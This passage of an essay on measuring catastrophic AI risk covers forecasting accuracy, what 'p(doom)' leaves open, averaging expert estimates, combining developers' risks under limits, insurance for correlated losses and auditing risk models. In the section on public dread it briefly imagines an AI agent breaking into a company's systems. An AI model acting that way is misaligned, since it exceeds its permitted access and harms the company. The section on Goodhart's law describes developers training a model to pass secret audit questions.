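In biology, forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help the 153 novices in the laboratory trial much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate what people will do with the models.

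The trial's results barely changed forecasts of the larger danger. Beforehand, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their forecast. The forecasters' median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only about double the risk.

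Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whom to believe about long-term ones either. FRI found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The two kinds of question may require different skills, or 38 questions may have been too few to measure accuracy well.

### What "p(doom)" leaves open

People in AI often state their "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to disaster. The term specifies neither the disaster nor the date, and some people give the probability on the assumption that very powerful AI arrives. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that such AI arrives this century, and a 20% chance that it would then permanently disempower humanity. Suppose the researcher also expects extinction in a quarter of the cases where humanity is disempowered. The researcher could truthfully give a p(doom) of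 20%, 16% or 4%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares the tournament's results with philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which it describes as the total chance of extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years and includes all existential catastrophes, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

The term also doesn't specify how people will respond to the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that sells. Two researchers with the same view of the technology may give estimates of 5% and 30% because one expects strict regulation and the other expects none.

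People interpret the same p(doom) differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They start from political legitimacy, arguing that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open models, owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a controversial belief. This premise is less neutral than it sounds, since people might equally object to being exposed to a danger just because someone else believes it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction,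 a political position that doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are.

They then argue that nobody can provide such a justification. Estimates from past cases need a reference class, a set of similar events, and they find the proposed ones, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, uninformative about losing control of AI. Estimates from theory need a reliable model of technology and politics, which doesn't exist. The remaining estimates are guesses that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

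In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that many serious risks, including nuclear war, lack a clear reference class, and people have to reason about them anyway. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. The site's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. But unlike forecasters of extinction, those forecasters could watch an army assemble and learn within months whether they were right.

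Another of Hickman's examples supports the use of numbers, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyber attack that shuts down the American power grid. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack that leaves a one in a thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The contradiction would be hard to detect if the sceptic had used words such as "negligible" and "small" instead of numbers.

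Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can establish a good forecasting record for rare events. Such a record might otherwise be a reason to trust a forecaster who gives no explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first forecaster needs about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. Under squared error, another common score, it takes about a trillion.

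Much of this difficulty comes from the set-up, in which 99% of the questions can't separate the two forecasters. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,400 would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. Cruder errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the estimates are probably too high, by the same arithmetic as for the clean record. We can therefore test whether people exaggerate rare risks in general. But no collection of 300 events resembles human extinction, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

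They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how large the bias is. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, which suggests that some estimates may be too low.

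The most common reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safeguard costs society $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.2%. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower. Collman and colleagues make the same point about five companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025. They argue that leaving a risk out of a framework amounts to assuming it is small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left out the risk from highly persuasive models because it didn't yet understand that risk well enough. They want developers to put a number on such risks, even if the number is a guess.

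A guessed probability is more useful as a range than as a single number. In the safeguard example, experts who estimate 0.38% and 3% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates lead to the same choice. If their estimates were 0.01% and 3%, they would lead to opposite choices, and averaging them would only hide the conflict.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median can't by itself justify a costly restriction. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a probability judgement without a reference class. One reader objected that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and that a policy should help in that case too.

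They do see a use for forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But the milestone has to be worth forecasting. Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence by 2040, but it defined this as performance on graduate exams.

### Means, medians and the spread between experts

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the mean is about 2%, roughly 200 times higher. Almost all of the mean comes from the 1 in 10 estimate. If that estimate rose to 50%, the mean would rise to about 10% and the median would stay the same.

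The right figure depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert is equally likely to have the correct view, the mean is the probability to use when calculating expected harm. If all five are making rough estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five estimates) is more sensible, at about 1 in 6,300. For larger probabilities, analysts often take the geometric mean of the odds instead. People who discussed *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed over which average should be the default.

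In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that mean estimates are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Such a statement describes the spread of opinion well but can make people complacent. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is very probably below 1%, yet the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5.1%.

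A narrow spread of estimates doesn't prove that the experts know more. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models were probably trained on much the same texts, including published surveys, so their agreement is not 241 separate pieces of evidence. The biology forecasters' estimates also moved closer together in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The results were new evidence, but seeing other people's forecasts can produce agreement even without new evidence.

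Surveys can ask experts for more than a single number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided their probability among several levels of harm, under more than one assumption about how hard people would try to reduce the risks. Answers in this form can show whether two experts disagree about how likely harm is or about how bad it would be.

Heron's developer could report a panel's forecasts like this: "We asked 12 experts for the chance that people using Heron kill at least 1,000 people in 2027, with our current filters. The median was 1 in 10,000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The mean was 0.9%, or 0.07% without the highest answer of 10%. The experts disagreed most about whether attackers could obtain materials, and we have no data on that."

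## Which decision needs which metric

If the panel's median is right, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people using Heron kill at least 1,000 people in 2027. A regulator could compare that figure with a legal limit. But a hospital manager couldn't use it to decide how many beds to keep free, and an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium, because it gives neither the number of casualties nor the cost. The next table pairs each decision with a metric that suits it and one that often misleads.

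| Decision | Suitable metric | Misleading metric |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: release a model | Risk added since a fixed date, with the total risk after safeguards beside it | Risk added compared with a competitor's latest model |
| Developer: choose between safeguards | Expected harm prevented per dollar, after attackers adapt | Share of requests blocked |
| Lawmaker or regulator: limit all developers | Yearly chance that all developers together cause harm above a stated level | Chance per model or per developer |
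| Members of the public: judge what they must bear | Risk to their own group, with who benefits and who decided | Average risk per person, or the word "low" |
| Insurer: price and cap cover | Expected yearly loss under the cap, and the loss if claims arrive together | Average of past claims |
| Security and emergency planners: prepare | Size and speed of specific attacks, and the chance of exceeding capacity | Expected deaths per year |
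| Auditor: check compliance | Test results and safeguards, compared with thresholds set in advance | The developer's own risk estimate |

### Releasing a model and choosing safeguards

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system has to weigh benefits as well as risks. Ziosi and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions poorly, because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from climate planning called robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

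Suppose Heron 2's developer estimates the benefit to society minus the harm, in millions of dollars a year, for three futures.

| Option | Few attackers | Many attackers | A major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 100 | 20 | −900 |
| Release with a filter | 90 | 60 | −50 |
| Delay for six months | 40 | 35 | 10 |

No option is best in every future. But if "few attackers" and "many attackers" are equally likely, releasing with the filter beats releasing without it on average, however likely a major attack is. It also beats a delay if the chance of a major attack is below about 38%. The developer therefore only needs good evidence that the chance is well below or well above 38%, not an exact probability.

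Choosing between safeguards requires even less precision. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop of 22 experts regarded many current risk models as lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Suppose a risk model covers nine scenarios with a total risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, and that a filter would remove half of this risk while identity checks would remove a quarter. The filter is probably the better choice if it doesn't do much worse than identity checks on the scenarios left out. But the developer can't use the total of 4 in 10,000 to claim that it meets a limit of 5 in 10,000, because the missing scenarios may add more than 1 in 10,000.

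Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of total damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, the agreement is some reason to trust the ranking, though a weaker one if both models leave out the same scenarios.

### Adding up risk across developers

Suppose a law allows each of ten developers a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and all ten are exactly at the limit. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

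$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.00996,$$

or about 1 in 100. Over ten years it is about 9.5%. An auditor who visited every company would find no violation. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management often focus on the processes of individual companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

The risks are unlikely to be independent, since developers use similar training methods and may share the same blind spots. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one disaster lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks:

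$$\max_i p_i \le P(\text{at least one}) \le \sum_i p_i.$$

Here that means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The next table gives the yearly chances for three cases in which a developer's own risk is 1 in 1,000.

| Source of the risk | At least one disaster | All ten at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 1.0% | Practically zero |
| Half from separate faults, half from one shared fault | 0.55% | 0.05% |
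| One shared fault | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year in every row. A regulator who looked only at the chance of at least one disaster would prefer all ten developers to have the same fault, although ten simultaneous disasters could overwhelm any response. To avoid this mistake, the regulator needs to know the chance of exceeding each of several levels of harm.

Even the upper limit of 1 in 100 no longer holds if models are more dangerous in combination. Suppose each pair of models gives attackers an extra 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that neither model could cause alone. A developer that tested only its own model would not find this risk. Ten models form 45 pairs, which adds about 0.09 percentage points to the annual risk, and twenty models form 190 pairs, which adds about 0.38 points.

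Suppose a government sets a risk budget that limits the yearly chance of disaster from all developers combined to 1 in 1,000, and reserves a fifth of it for newcomers and for models that people have already downloaded. If ten developers split the rest equally, each gets 1 in 12,500. All of them would have to use the same harm level, period and baseline, and somebody would need the power to refuse an eleventh developer once the reserve ran out.

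The budget would also need a margin for error. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger safety buffers where measurement is worse and where the risk is more severe. If estimates may be ten times too low, each developer would have to show an estimate below 1 in 125,000. No current method can reliably distinguish that from 1 in 12,500. For now, a regulator could use such a budget to decide how strict safeguards should be, but could not enforce it as a numerical limit.

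A regulator must also decide whether a developer may trade one risk against another. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators once limited the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. In 2016, they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have exceeded the old debris limit but would meet the combined one.

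Pooling risks under a single limit lets a company reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce. This works for rockets because the pooled dangers all cause the same kind of harm. For AI, it would require a common unit for fraud, epidemics and political manipulation. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. A total limit combined with a separate ceiling for each risk would keep some of the flexibility without letting a company offset a higher risk of an epidemic with a lower risk of fraud.

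### Should a risk limit decide releases?

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold reflects public concern better than a limit on compute or ability, because it refers directly to harm. It can also make safety spending consistent across dangers. A company that sets ability limits separately for each danger might unknowingly accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 from cyber attacks and 1 in 100,000 from biological ones. Setting the risk threshold in advance also commits the company to act on its risk estimate.

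The main argument against basing the decision on such a limit is that the estimates are unreliable. This is partly because the evidence is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers.

A limit also gives developers a reason to report low estimates, so the rule for choosing which estimate to report matters as much as the limit. Suppose the true risk from a model is 1 in 1,000, ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000, and each expert panel is equally likely to estimate the risk correctly, ten times too low or ten times too high. With one panel, the model passes a third of the time. If the developer may consult five independent panels and report the lowest estimate, the model passes 87% of the time. If the developer must report the median of the five, the model passes 21% of the time.

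Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also describe giving each assessor only one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the materials or releasing the agent. An assessor who sees one step can't easily tell which answer would let the model pass. But each assessor must still estimate the chance that their step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, or multiplying the estimates will give the wrong probability for the whole attack.

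They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. For example, suppose one group attempts the earlier four-stage attack each year, with success probabilities of 50%, 2%, 10% and 5%. If the limit is a 1 in 4,000 chance of a successful attack per year, the chance of acquiring the materials can rise from 2% to at most 10%, because 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 / 4,000. The developer would then require stronger safeguards for any model that might raise that chance to 10%, or to 5% if it wanted a safety margin. Testers can check each model for that ability without estimating the whole risk again.

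This is a sensible use of weak estimates, but it gives up some of the commitment that made a limit attractive. Koessler and colleagues expect other considerations to influence a release, including whether a competitor will soon release a similar model. A company that may override its limit for that reason has made only a weak commitment. They also make a stronger suggestion, in which the estimate could determine who decides. If it crosses the limit, the company could be obliged to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

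Companies can also improve their score on a metric without reducing the danger, and they have more reason to do so once a regulator makes the metric a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose an auditor has 200 dangerous questions, and Heron 2 answers 10% of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse those questions, it might answer only 0.5% of them but still answer 8% of new ones. The score would have improved twentyfold while the danger fell by a fifth. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often.

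Developers can just as easily improve a calculated metric without reducing the risk. Leaving the pathogen scenario off Heron's list would lower its calculated expected deaths from 1.3 to 0.3 a year. A regulator can guard against this by setting a minimum list of scenarios and requiring developers to explain any change.

### Who sets the limit, and how benefits enter

The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation, while AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit, and Caputo and colleagues would leave decisions about acceptable risk to governments and public deliberation. They warn that companies may neglect safety when it loses them business, and that this pressure is greatest for the most capable systems, which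 also carry the most risk.

Knowing how likely a disaster is does not give anyone the authority to impose that risk on other people. This applies to companies too, even though they have the technical knowledge and somebody has to decide on a limit while there is no law. A company can legitimately set itself a stricter limit than the public requires, but not a looser one.

Moving the decision to a regulator does not by itself make it democratic. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski warns that risk regulation tends to assume a technology will be used and only needs fixing, and that it can present policy choices as technical ones. The scope of a limit is one such choice. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only harm that follows directly from developing or using a model. This would include misuse by criminals but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs. That scope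 makes the limit workable, but choosing it is a political decision about whose losses count.

According to Koessler and colleagues, governments have three main ways to set an acceptable level of risk: infer it from the risks people already accept, copy another industry, or compare costs with benefits. Copying gives little guidance because, in one survey of industries and countries, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

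Comparing harms with benefits is rare, but maritime regulators have done it. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated how much revenue aviation earns for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $1 billion of revenue, a shipping business with $2 billion in annual revenue would be allowed up to two deaths a year.

Revenue is a bad measure of AI's value to society. Koessler and colleagues note that it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. It can also overstate the benefit of a particular release. If Heron 2 earns $5 billion by taking customers from Osprey, which did the same work almost as well, society has gained far less than $5 billion. Caputo and colleagues would eventually count benefits too, but would focus on measuring harm until the two can be compared properly. That caution is reasonable for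 setting a limit, but a regulator deciding whether to delay a model that could help treat a disease can't ignore the patients who would wait longer.

### What people are asked to bear

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour by comparing deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefits of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

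If Starr's factor applied to AI, and Heron's users willingly accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, people who had never chosen to use it might accept only 1 in 100 million. A metric that combines the deaths of users and bystanders hides this difference, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be bystanders.

Behaviour is evidence of consent only if people know the risks and have alternatives. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly what they thought of current risks. Participants thought the risks of many activities were too high, which counts against assuming that people accept the risks they live with.

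Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that experts' ratings of danger closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings also reflected dread, which covers a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. They also rated unfamiliar risks higher. Two groups of laypeople ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

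An AI-enabled epidemic would score high on nearly all of these characteristics. One response is that officials should ignore dread, because acting on it leads to more deaths. If $10 million could prevent either 20 fraud-related suicides or one expected death from an engineered virus, a government that spent the money on the virus because it is more frightening would let 19 more people die on average.

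This argument is strong where fear rests on a mistaken belief about how likely or how large a harm is. It doesn't resolve the objections about consent and fairness, which don't depend on such a mistake. Slovic also gives a reason to take some small accidents seriously. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused few if any deaths, but people reasonably took it as a sign that reactors were less well understood than they had been told. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems and does little damage can likewise be a sign that such agents are less well understood than people had been told.

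Averages are especially poor at showing unfairness. Suppose Heron causes ten expected deaths a year, all in a country of five million people where nobody can buy it. The average annual risk per person is 1.2 in a billion worldwide but 2 in a million in that country, which is twice the level that Britain's safety regulator calls broadly acceptable. Some industries already protect particular groups. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues.

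### Insurance, correlated claims and caps

A model that meets its risk limits can still injure people, and Kaminski notes that risk regulation typically isn't designed to compensate them. Liability law is meant to do that, and insurance helps ensure that the money is available.

An insurer starts with the annual expected loss. Suppose 1,000 firms use Heron, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects $10 million in claims, or $10,000 per firm. If the claims are independent, the chance that they exceed $20 million in a year is below 0.2%. But all the firms use the same model. If a single flaw would cause all 1,000 claims together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims in one year.

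The insurer needs enough capital to pay in a bad year, and investors charge for providing it, say five cents a year per dollar. If claims are independent, $10 million on top of the expected claims is enough, and the price is $10,500 per firm before administrative costs and profit. If claims are fully correlated, the insurer needs $990 million on top of the expected claims, and the price rises to $59,500. That is almost six times as much for the same expected loss.

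The insurer can instead cap what it pays for any one event. With a cap of $100 million, its expected loss from the shared flaw falls to $1 million a year. After such an event, each firm would receive $100,000 towards a $1 million loss, and the firms, the people they harmed or the state would bear the other $900 million. A low premium for capped cover is therefore no evidence that the risk to society is low.

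Nuclear power is the main precedent for capped insurance backed by a whole industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, the operators of large American reactors buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides how to deal with any further damage.

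The shared layer gives each operator a financial reason to care about the other operators' safety. A similar pool for AI developers would address some of the aggregation problem, because a careless company would endanger its competitors' money. But the nuclear arrangement would be hard to copy. A reactor's location and operator are known, whereas investigators may never learn which AI model an attacker used, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may have no money to contribute. A cap can also prove far too low. Japan required ¥120 billion of cover for each nuclear site, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much.

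In 2026, many insurers were deciding what to exclude from coverage for ordinary businesses that use AI. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The law firm Jones Day (2026) stresses that the exclusion is optional and that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some AI losses. The exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code (quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

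Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these exclusions, though nobody knew how many would adopt them. The insurer Berkley had already introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other kinds of policy, including cover for company directors. Older policies may still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. One lawyer expected some insurers to charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it. Joe Lam of Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, argued that without exclusions underwriters might turn customers away.

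Past AI claims are a poor guide to catastrophic losses. Carrier Management cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which the number of AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. An insurer could use these cases to price a policy against copyright claims, but they contain almost no information about the cost of an attack on a power grid. To estimate that cost, the insurer would need invented scenarios like those Carpenter and colleagues propose giving to underwriters.

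### Preparing for an attack

Emergency planners also need scenarios, but with different details. Suppose a city faces a 1 in 10 chance each year of a chemical attack that injures 50 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that injures 5,000. Each adds five expected patients a year. The city's hospitals have 200 spare beds, enough for everyone injured in the smaller attack, but the larger one would leave 4,800 people without a bed.

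Hospital planners need to know the number of patients per day and the chance that it exceeds what the hospitals can handle. The number of beds needed depends on how quickly people fall ill as well as how many do. If a pathogen made 5,000 people ill at an even rate over 50 weeks, and each patient stayed for a week, 100 beds would be enough. If all 5,000 fell ill on one day, they would need 5,000 beds. The chance of exceeding capacity helps planners decide whether extra beds are worth their cost, but not how many to buy.

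Security planners, who try to prevent attacks, also have to allow for attackers who change their target or method in response to a defence.

### Who builds, checks and discloses risk models

An auditor needs questions that two competent people would answer the same way, such as whether the developer set its threshold before testing, ran the agreed number of attempts and put the required safeguards in place. Whether Heron 2 adds less than $1 billion of expected harm is harder to audit, because expert panels' estimates can differ tenfold. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies treat a capability threshold as a reason to stop a release and others as a trigger for safeguards, and that companies often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's Code of Practice requires. An auditor could find a missing margin without estimating any risk. Passing the audit would show that the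 developer had followed its rules, but those rules might still be too lax.

Somebody still has to build and check the risk models that good rules depend on. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators to test, challenge or extend them with their own information. No organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. The paper lists random assignment of evaluators as one way to reduce conflicts of interest, since developers then can't reward lenient auditors by choosing them.

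People who build risk models need to know both the field in question, such as virology, and how AI changes work in it. Few know both, which is one reason some researchers use language models as substitute experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because AI systems would help estimate the danger from similar systems. Caputo and colleagues say that governments are better placed than companies to estimate the number and skill of attackers.

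The workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which developers would share general findings widely and give the detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. The public might learn that a risk model divides a biological attack into four stages, but not which materials are easiest to obtain. This protects against misuse but prevents outsiders from repeating the calculation. A reviewer with full access could partly make up for this by publishing whether the result holds up and which assumptions it depends on most.

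Developers may also stay silent because disclosing a danger before they have fixed it exposes them to lawsuits. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. This protection should probably expire if the developer doesn't act, or it would also protect companies that disclose a danger and never fix it. Participants also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects reports because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator.

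Another proposal is an international body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would compare independent risk models and summarise them for governments. Participants recognised that the climate panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious conclusions. An AI panel would face the same pressure, as well as commercial pressure from developers. A smaller group of specialists could work faster, but it might struggle to win public trust or obtain the companies' data.

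Risk models also go out of date. The experts generally agreed that scheduled updates are not enough, and that a new AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a key assumption should also prompt an update. Frequent updates can undermine limits set in advance, because a developer could present a convenient change as an improvement. Jackson and colleagues expect such limits to need simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. A regulator could keep a simple version for enforcement, change it only through a public procedure, and let researchers revise a more detailed version whenever new evidence warrants it.
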